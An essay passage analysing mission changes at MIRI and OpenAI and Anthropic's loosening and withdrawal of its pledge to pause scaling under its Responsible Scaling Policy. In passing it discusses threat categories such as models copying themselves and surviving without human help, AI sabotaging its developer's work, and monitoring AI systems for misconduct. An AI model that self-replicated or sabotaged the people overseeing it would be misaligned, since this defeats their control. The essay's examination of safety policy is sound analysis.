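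Vagueness alone doesn't explain why these revisions mostly made the threshold harder to meet. But three revisions are too few to establish a motive, and a company determined never to cross its threshold would probably not have announced in November that it had done so. Anthropic could have waited for better data, or pointed to the system card and said that no model qualified. Its decision fits the more charitable half of Mowshowitz's prediction. Anthropic also had a reason for candour that it lacked when it wrote its safety policy, because a company can be liable to investors for misleading them in a prospectus.

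The announcement also brought less demanding commitments than it would have earlier. If Anthropic had found "dramatic acceleration" in 2025, its policy would have required security against state-level attackers. In November 2026 the same finding committed it mainly to doing security research, monitoring its own development work more closely, testing its models and publishing reports.

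## Replacing the mission

A mission has no deadline, so it cannot fail in the way that Simon's chess prediction did. But founders choose a mission, and the type of organization to pursue it, based on what they expect to happen. They may expect that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind, or that donations will cover the costs. If they are wrong, the organization has to decide how much of its original purpose to keep.

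Two AI organizations have left long written records of how they changed their missions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, set out to build superhuman AI and now campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that did not seek a financial return and now controls one of the most valuable companies in the world.

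### Displacement and succession

Sociologists have long studied organizations that outlive or lose sight of their purposes, and they distinguish two ways this can happen.

In goal displacement, something that began as a means becomes the end. Robert Michels described it in 1911 among the leaders of European socialist parties, who had built large organizations to bring about socialism and came to care more about protecting the organizations. Robert Merton found the same pattern in bureaucrats who follow a rule even when that defeats its purpose.

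Goal succession is when an organization openly takes up a new goal because it has reached the old one or can no longer hope to reach it. The classic account is David Sills's *The Volunteers* (1957), a study of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine. When trials showed in 1955 that the vaccine worked, the foundation had thousands of local chapters, and polio was about to disappear. Sills thought the foundation was well placed to find another cause, partly because its volunteers valued it for more than its work on polio. In 1958 it turned to birth defects.

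Succession is fairly easy to document because the organization announces it, while displacement is harder to see because the official goal stays the same. The evidence for displacement is what people choose when the goal and the means conflict, so a change in a mission's wording is only weak evidence of it.

### From building AI to stopping it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who also funded it. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it kept a version of that name until 2013. It originally aimed to build AI smarter than people, and to do it soon. Yudkowsky saw no need for separate work on safety because he believed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and act on it.

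Yudkowsky gave up this belief over the next few years. In 2001 the institute published his long treatise on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose designers have deliberately given it goals that are good for people. He came to think that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still want almost anything, so nobody should build one without first knowing how to make it safe. Nobody had a superhuman machine to test, and he changed his mind by thinking about the problem, which makes this an unusual kind of failed forecast. He was very open about the change, and gave his fullest account in a series of essays in 2008, where he wrote that his earlier plan could have destroyed the world.

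For most of the next two decades the institute worked on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe, much of it mathematics about how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. This work depended on two further forecasts: that a small group could make enough progress on the theory, and that it would have enough time before someone else built advanced AI. In 2017 the institute began a new line of research into ways to build AI that would not rely on standard machine learning methods and would be easier to understand and direct. The following year it announced that it would keep most of its results private by default, in case they helped people build dangerous AI sooner.

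In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, told its supporters that this work had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He also wrote that the research was moving too slowly given how soon he thought AGI might come, so it made more sense to look for another plan than to continue.

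Few research organizations are so blunt with their donors. But because the institute had kept the research private, outsiders could not judge how badly it had gone or which of Soares's three explanations was right. They had to rely on the institute's own account, much as they had when it was hopeful about the research.

For the next few years, the institute had no main research programme to replace this one. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would now come ahead of research. He said the institute no longer expected technical research on AI safety to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down. The institute had also expected little from the public or from governments, but the reaction to ChatGPT and its successors in 2023 was more receptive than its leaders had thought likely. Its new aim was an international agreement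 to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

That decision had several consequences. The institute's remaining researchers on the theory of agents left during 2024 to work independently. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the institute's staff have since drafted a treaty based on the book's proposal.

Goal succession describes the change of the early 2000s well, because the institute openly replaced its goal of building AI as fast as possible. The 2024 change is closer to a new strategy. Bourgon presented the institute's underlying purpose, a good outcome from the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, as unchanged, and policy work is another means to it. There is little sign of goal displacement, since the institute told donors that its research had failed and then let the researchers go, which it would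 be unlikely to do if it had come to value the research for its own sake.

A sceptic could point out that the institute has kept the same leading thinkers through every failed belief, and that its conclusions have always left it with urgent work to do. The 2024 strategy also depends on the forecast that nobody will learn to make superhuman AI safe in time, which many researchers dispute.

### OpenAI's mission on its tax returns

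OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company whose goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way that would most benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI gave the same goal when it applied for tax exemption in 2016, and that its assets included a $10 million loan from Sam Altman.

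American charities have to describe their mission every year on a tax return. Willison (2026) collects OpenAI's answers in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and notes that they carry some legal weight, since the tax authorities can use them to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

| Tax year | Mission in brief | "Safely" | "Safe AI technology" | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
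|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, help the world build safe AI, share plans openly | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 and 2019 | The same, without the sentence on sharing | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, but "humanity" instead of "humanity as a whole" | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, and develop and deploy safe AI | No | Yes | Yes |
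| 2022 and 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that safely benefits humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No | No | No |

The last change attracted wide attention in early 2026. OpenAI had used the word "safely" in only two of its eight previous filings, but Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that it was in all of them. The word does not occur in the missions for 2016 and 2018, which Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax data, reproduces in full. OpenAI also did not use it in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, and Intellispect, a similar website, gives the 2021 mission as AI "that benefits humanity". OpenAI added "safely" in its return for 2022 and kept it in the 2023 return, as Gioino's own list of the wordings shows. That list contains six versions, so OpenAI changed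 the statement five times, not six.

Her broader point is correct. The mission in the 2024 return is the first not to mention safe AI in any form. But elsewhere in the same return, in describing the year's work, OpenAI still wrote of the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity" and listed a new committee to oversee safety and security.

In 2021 OpenAI changed its mission from a goal to "help the world build safe AI technology" to one of developing and deploying the technology itself. This edit received less attention than the removal of "safely" but may matter more.

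### The argument from funding

OpenAI has explained its changes of structure as the result of wrong forecasts about money. It made the case most fully in a post of December 2024, when it was preparing to restructure. The argument runs as follows:

1. A nonprofit was suitable as long as donations could pay for the research. In its early days, OpenAI (2024) recalls, it thought that progress depended on the ideas of top researchers and that large computing clusters mattered less.
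2. This forecast was wrong. By March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced its first for-profit company, it had found that the most impressive systems also used the most computing power. It had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned".
3. Donations could not pay for that much computing. OpenAI had raised $137 million in cash and estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion, or 73 times as much.
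4. Investors could pay for it, but they wanted a return. OpenAI therefore created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.
5. The $10 billion estimate was also much too low. By 2024 OpenAI needed "more capital than we'd imagined" again, and investors providing such sums wanted ordinary shares without a cap.

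In October 2025 OpenAI converted its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which can issue ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI's accounts fit the early part of this story. In 2016 it spent $11.2 million, 63 percent of it on salaries and benefits and 21 percent on cloud computing. By 2018 it was spending $51.5 million, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, and the share for salaries and benefits had fallen to 30 percent. Computing probably accounts for most of the difference, though the published summary does not break it down. The forecast that AI would need far more computing power has also held up well. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment.

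Another forecast about money failed sooner. In 2019 OpenAI planned to focus on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI". But to raise more capital, it had to show that its technology could earn money before then, so in 2020 it released its first product, which let selected developers build its GPT-3 language model into their own software.

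This argument is incomplete because it shows only that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to build AGI, while the mission was that AGI should benefit everyone, whoever built it. An organization with that mission and too little money could have studied safety, advised governments or tested other companies' models. OpenAI allowed for this in its 2018 Charter, which said it would try to build AGI directly but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome. OpenAI even promised to stop competing in some circumstances. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI," in a passage quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring.

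OpenAI argues that leading the field gives it influence over everyone else in it, and it points to other organizations that have followed its example. This is plausible, since a laboratory without frontier models would have had less say over how companies test and release them. But OpenAI's success also attracted competitors and capital to the field, which raised the amount of money it needed to stay ahead. The failed forecast explains why OpenAI needed investors only if we assume that it had to be among the leaders.

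The forecast does not clearly explain every change in the mission either. OpenAI dropped its promise of open sharing from its tax return for 2018, which it filed in November 2019, after it had taken on investors. But in its 2018 Charter, written before the for-profit company existed, OpenAI had already said that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Investors are also unlikely to have asked OpenAI to delete "safely" from its mission.

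### Profit or old wording

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability and was the first to notice the new mission, argues that it is a sign OpenAI is now putting profit ahead of safe products. He adds that it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety, because neither mission includes it.

The timing partly supports this reading. In late 2024 OpenAI received $6.6 billion that, according to Gioino, would turn into debt unless the company restructured to let investors own shares with uncapped profits. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, and signed the tax return with the new mission three weeks later. Ebrahim notes in The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalized a $41 billion investment two months after the change.

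OpenAI's attitude to shareholders had also changed. In 2017 Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In December 2024 OpenAI listed the same restriction as a defect of its structure, saying the board could not directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission.

This explanation is hard to separate from the one about funding, because investors provide money in return for profit. One test is whether OpenAI proposed to give up more than investors required. In December 2024 it planned for the new company to "run and control" its operations while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Ten months later, after discussions with two state attorneys general, OpenAI completed a version in which the nonprofit kept control of the company, and SoftBank still invested.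 So, at least in terms of formal control, the original plan gave up more than OpenAI needed to in order to raise the money.

People disagree about how much that control matters. The foundation owns about 26 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints and can remove the company's directors. Critics of an earlier outline of the plan argued in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* that the mission would play a much weaker role than before. A public benefit corporation must consider interests other than its shareholders', but its board decides how to weigh them. The terms are stricter on safety. According to Claims Journal (2026), the company's board must consider only the mission, not financial issues, when it decides questions of safety and security, and a committee of the foundation's board may be able to halt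 a release.

A more innocent explanation of the new wording is that OpenAI finally copied its public mission onto its tax return. OpenAI's 2018 Charter said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the open letter against the restructuring quotes the nonprofit's articles of incorporation in the same words. Its 2020 return still gave the old goal of advancing digital intelligence, then a few paragraphs later described its mission as the development of AGI that benefits humanity. On this account, nobody had to decide to delete "safely", because OpenAI replaced the whole paragraph containing the word with a sentence it had been using for years.

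This is the best explanation of where the sentence came from, but it doesn't explain the timing. OpenAI had kept revising the old text, rewriting it for 2021 and adding "safely" for 2022. For several years after it took investors' money, it also kept telling the tax authorities that it was unconstrained by a need for financial return, and last did so in November 2024. It dropped the phrase only when its investors were about to hold ordinary shares, or already did. The sentence it adopted was also shorter than its 2019 version, which continued "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world".

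OpenAI has been less consistent than MIRI about admitting changes. In December 2024 it wrote that it had "rephrased" its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The following October, Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI was founded in 2015, that its mission is to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity, and that it remains dedicated to "that same mission". Taylor did not mention there that the founders had worded the mission differently and had included a promise about money.

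### Whether the means replaced the goal

Goal displacement describes OpenAI better than goal succession, because OpenAI has never announced that it reached or abandoned its original goal. Raising capital and building AGI both began as means to that goal, and the organization has rearranged itself around them. The nonprofit had 113 employees in 2018. Most of the staff moved to the for-profit company the next year, and by 2024 the nonprofit had one employee.

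OpenAI's 2019 structure included several safeguards to keep the mission from being displaced. It capped profits, allowed only a minority of board members to hold a financial stake, and barred those members from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A purple box at the top of the investors' paperwork warned them that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI also reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes", and in 2025 it removed the profit cap.

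OpenAI can reply that the restructuring gave the nonprofit far more wealth to give away, which is the kind of power that matters most to a charity. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024. After the restructuring, it held shares worth about $130 billion and committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI. If the company's purpose was to pay for benefits to humanity, it had started to do so on a scale the founders could not have reached with donations.

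The foundation's wealth now depends on the company's share price, so even the charity has a financial reason to want faster growth. There is a stronger case that the mission has been displaced by the assumption that OpenAI itself must build AGI. Under the Charter this was optional, but OpenAI's argument from funding depends on it. Whether profit has also displaced the mission depends on what OpenAI does when safety would cost it a great deal of money, and none of the six versions of its mission statement is specific enough to settle that.

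## Withdrawing the promise to pause at Anthropic

OpenAI's mission statement doesn't say what the company would do if safety became very expensive. Anthropic addressed this in September 2023, when it promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to stop making its models more capable if its safeguards fell behind, and to wait until they caught up. It withdrew this promise on February 24, 2026, without ever having paused under it.

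The withdrawal surprised many people, but Anthropic had been loosening the terms since October 2024, and the man who led the final rewrite had been arguing for it for a year.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. The more harm a model could do, the stricter the precautions. By a catastrophe, Anthropic meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused. The 2023 levels were these:

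- ASL-1: models that obviously pose no such risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. They need no special safeguards.
- ASL-2: models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Anthropic put its own model of the time, Claude 2, at this level.
- ASL-3: models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Criminals must be unlikely to succeed in stealing such a model, and experts who try to get dangerous help from the released version must fail.
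- ASL-4 and above: left for later. Anthropic described writing the policy as "building the airplane while flying it".

The central promise, printed in bold, was that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The promise covered training as well as release because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, for instance if someone steals it.

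Anthropic also described how a pause would start. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to warn early, with a sixfold margin before the danger threshold. If a model set off a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could write new tests if the old ones had been too cautious, but otherwise training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, executives would meet to decide whether to delete it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

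It called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant in the next year or two. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards twenty months later, in May 2025, within the forecast period.

### How the escape clause grew

The 2023 policy had a very narrow escape clause. Anthropic said it might substantially loosen its restrictions in "a situation of extreme emergency", but only after consulting governments. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help to prevent it.

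An ordinary competitor would not have qualified. In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out moving a model to a lower safety level on the grounds that other companies' language models had become dangerous too, since that could start a "race to the bottom". It might lower the level if the world's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere.

A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund say a much broader escape clause first appeared in this second version. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in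 risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic refused in a 2023 footnote to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. It accepted something close to that excuse in a 2024 footnote, but only if someone else had acted recklessly first.

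Anthropic also loosened some of its procedures. It dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was not precise enough to justify that number, and it doubled the maximum time between full assessments to six months. The rules became stricter in one way, since Anthropic now had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds.

By May 2025 a pause had also become less likely. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company would first look for quicker measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking some answers or moving the model to an isolated network. If these failed, it would withdraw or delete the model and not train anything as capable until the required security was in place. The company expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

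### The promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4, including tests for early signs of it, before training any ASL-3 model. This was meant to ensure that the company always knew the next threshold before it crossed the current one.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards but had no such tests for ASL-4. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that in October 2024 Anthropic had changed how the levels worked. The company later added, correctly, that it had capability thresholds for ASL-4. But these came without the detailed warning tests, and Anthropic had not yet worked out what the ASL-4 safeguards would be.

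Anthropic had cancelled the promise two months earlier. In the policy's changelog for March 2025, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" it because dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels and keeping the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. It was also using the safeguards on Opus 4 as a precaution and had not concluded that the model was ASL-3. If a company is free to cancel its own promises, then on this evidence Anthropic did not break this one. But the change was easy to miss, because Lovely found that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag it. A marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page did.

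About a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which it would soon have to meet. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who can get access to the systems that hold the model. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded one. Holden Karnofsky, who was by then working on the policy full time, has since written that some colleagues had believed ASL-3 would stop even technically skilled staff with authorized access. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available.

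Lovely asked what a commitment is worth if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic couldn't change the policy at will, because the board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body Anthropic set up to help keep it accountable. Nine months later, Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause with the board's approval.

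### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers four dangers. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
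| AI helps expert teams to make weapons far worse than any past catastrophe | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument, but good enough for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| AI that a company relies on sabotages its work | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not do this in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
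| AI automates or dramatically accelerates research | Do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and seek outside review | Strong arguments that users, thieves, insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry on known kinds of weapons and on sabotage. The gap between its plans and those recommendations is widest for the other two dangers, for which the old policy would have required security against states before the company could continue.

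Anthropic gave up promises about the future but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not weaken any safeguard already in use. They say Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could lower if its competitors were less careful, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix still contains a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone is close to a model that could dramatically accelerate research, it will delay until it has a strong safety argument or has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the evidence to tell whether either case applies. Karnofsky sees these promises mainly as a signal of intentions, and thinks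 they can do little good or harm as written.

The policy also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding public goals for Anthropic. One goal is to build a way of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of misconduct by staff or by other AI systems. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" lowering one simply because it has failed to reach it. In April, it reported that it had met two of the goals.

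Each Risk Report covers Anthropic's public models together with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The company must estimate the overall danger and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If its case depends on rivals posing similar dangers anyway, it must compare their models and safeguards with its own and list what it has done to alert the public and promote regulation. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

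This procedure now serves the purpose of the old escape clause. Under that clause, Anthropic would have had to take the extraordinary step of announcing that it was lowering its requirements, whereas it would now make the same argument in a section of a regular report.

Mowshowitz calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the new policy. Anthropic has kept the policy's structure in later revisions, including the latest, from July 2026. One of these revisions tightened the rules a little by letting the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

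### The forecasts that failed

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky gives the fullest explanation of the change. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. By his account, the policies had three purposes: to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to spread agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

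The forecast that failed most clearly was that tests would reveal a line between safe and dangerous models. METR's original proposal let a company continue past the line if reckless competitors had left it no other way to prevent the danger, as long as it openly declared that its own work was no longer safe. This exception only makes sense if the company knows it has crossed the line. Karnofsky now describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic was still in this zone on biological weapons nine months after it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It had partly anticipated the problem, writing in 2023 that tests for such risks were "fundamentally difficult".

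Anthropic also hoped that political will would follow once its models crossed a threshold. Governments have done much less than it wanted, but this forecast never had a proper test. By February 2026 the company had moved up only one level, as a precaution, while saying that it could not tell whether the model was dangerous. That was unlikely to alarm governments much. Nobody knows how they would have reacted if Anthropic had paused.

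It is harder to say whether the forecast about the highest safeguards failed. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that the safeguards it required were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later it warned that the strongest ones might be impossible without collective action. But it also said there that it had recognized from the start that it would probably need governments' help with some of them. Karnofsky had doubted all along that a company could protect its models from states if powerful AI came very soon. He assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't do, and that in the worst case they would "figure something out". This depended on political will, which never came, and was more of a gamble than a forecast.

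Anthropic's staff disagree about which of these problems mattered most. Karnofsky blames the policy's design flaws more than the weakness of regulation, which he already knew about. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, emphasizes a bad forecast more: "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point." Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these remarks and many of the reactions to the change.

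The dates support Karnofsky's account of his own motives. He began to push for the rewrite in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so most of the ambiguous evidence about biological weapons came too late to have given him the idea. Failed forecasts explain well why the promise was about to become very burdensome, but not why Anthropic withdrew it instead of accepting the burden or using its escape clause. That decision depended on a belief Karnofsky says he has always held, that careful companies should not slow down alone.

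### Whether a lone pause would reduce the danger

Anthropic argues that pausing is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses alone and the least careful ones set the pace of development, it says, the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

If Anthropic paused, others would plausibly carry on. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. But a pause by one company could still reduce the total danger. Suppose four companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.8 percent. If one company stops, it falls to 5.9 percent. To cancel out that reduction, the pause would have to raise the chance for each of the other three by about a third, to 2.7 percent.

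Whether independence is a fair assumption depends on the kind of danger. If one company turns a terrorist away, he can try another company's model, so a lone pause does little to reduce the danger from weapons if the other models are just as capable and less well guarded. But if the danger is that a company's own model will sabotage its work, pausing removes that company's share of the danger. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for weapons than for sabotage.

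The revised commitment is also weaker for a company in the lead. The old escape clause applied only if another developer had reached the threshold first or was about to. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach it first, even when the risk it adds is not small, and in April 2026 he thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead. The remaining promise to delay applies to Anthropic as the leader only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

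A pause could also reduce the danger by persuading other people to act. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have helped to solve the collective action problem. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate a pause would instead make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and make it easier for its competitors to raise money and hire people. He adds that a call to stop the race is more convincing from a company that is winning it. Both views are guesses, because no frontier company has tried a pause.

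Karnofsky accepts that it could one day be right for Anthropic to pause alone, and he has written a private document about when that would be. He opposes promising such a pause in advance because he doesn't trust himself to specify the right conditions.

People who accept Anthropic's premise can still ask why it had to drop the promise. Williams and Freund consider three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because they think a company should be honest about promises it won't keep. Karnofsky worries that if Anthropic had waited and used the clause, nobody would have been alarmed, and other companies would have learned that they could discard such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. But Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign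 harder for regulation than it has.

### Whether costly triggers distort the company's judgement

Under the old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky thought a pause would greatly damage the company and do the public little good, so he felt strong pressure to find that models were below the threshold.

This is a real problem with any rule that relies on a company to take the measurement and also penalizes it for a bad result. However, it is as good a reason to let somebody else do the measuring as to remove the penalty. Anthropic replies that no well-established organizations do this kind of work. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create them by promising to use them.

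Anthropic's behaviour in May 2025 is mildly reassuring. When it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it added safeguards, as its policy required. But those safeguards were nearly ready and within the company's means, so the episode doesn't show what it would have done if an honest assessment had required a pause of several years.

The new policy reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. Anthropic still has a commercial reason to report that its models are safe, and it now also has to argue that their benefits justify the risks. That judgement is harder for outsiders to check than whether a model has passed a test. Williams and Freund warned that using the old escape clause would have tempted the company to claim that it was adding very little risk. The company faces the same temptation whenever it compares itself with its rivals in a Risk Report.

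Chris Painter of METR was concerned that without fixed lines, danger could increase so gradually that no single moment sets off an alarm, which he called "frog-boiling". He liked the emphasis on public reporting, but took the change as further evidence that methods of assessing risk are not keeping up with the models.

### Whether achievable goals work better

Karnofsky compares the old policy to trying for a world record in a 5K, when the runner would finish faster by trying to beat their own best time.

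Karnofsky's main evidence is Anthropic's work on ASL-3. To stop people from tricking its models into helping with weapons, Anthropic had to invent good filters, build them into its products, keep their costs down, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the companies that resell its models to use them too. This required work from people across the company who had other priorities. He believes they would not have managed it without something very much like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

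The goals for ASL-4, by contrast, were so remote that staff could either try "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste a lot of money, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky also worries that the old policy's focus on preventing model theft drew attention away from duller kinds of security.

This comparison is imperfect because ASL-3 was achievable and also backed by a threat. Anthropic could not release a model that needed the safeguards until it had them or something as good. Karnofsky thinks most of the motivation came from everybody knowing that the company had publicly adopted the goal and that its leaders supported it. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations will make the company fear embarrassment as much, and Karnofsky agrees that the question is open. The Roadmap will help to settle it, because Anthropic has kept the public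 goals and removed the threat.

A company that sets its own goals can also choose easy ones. Williams and Freund suggest that, alongside the Roadmap, Anthropic could have made firm promises that demanded little of it, such as minimum staffing or funding for its goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a set level of ability.

Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to have a Roadmap, but it is only a reason to drop the promise to pause if the company can't have both. He says it can't, because teams need to know whether to work on what is feasible or on what would make the risks very low. This seems too strong, since many organizations have both an annual plan and a rule about when to stop. But he is probably right that a rule nobody expects to follow is bad for planning.

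### Whether readers were misled

Anthropic encouraged people to take the promise seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP and stressed that it was acting unilaterally. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, understood the policy in much the same way. In remarks the institute reproduces, she said that if Anthropic couldn't make its tools safe, "they would stop building them".

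Some employees stated the commitment to pause more emphatically than the policy did. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the bold text and called such complaints lazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

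Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But in 2023 it wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting a test, and it mentioned a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the central promise would last. From October 2024 a careful reader had less reason to think so, because the policy's footnotes contained the broader escape clause. Hubinger says he meant only that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them.

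Some Anthropic staff concede much of the criticism. Karnofsky says it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 gave "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than now made sense. He called this "pretty poor judgement", including on his own part. Habryka thought Karnofsky had been consistent throughout, but another LessWrong commenter disagreed, noting that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

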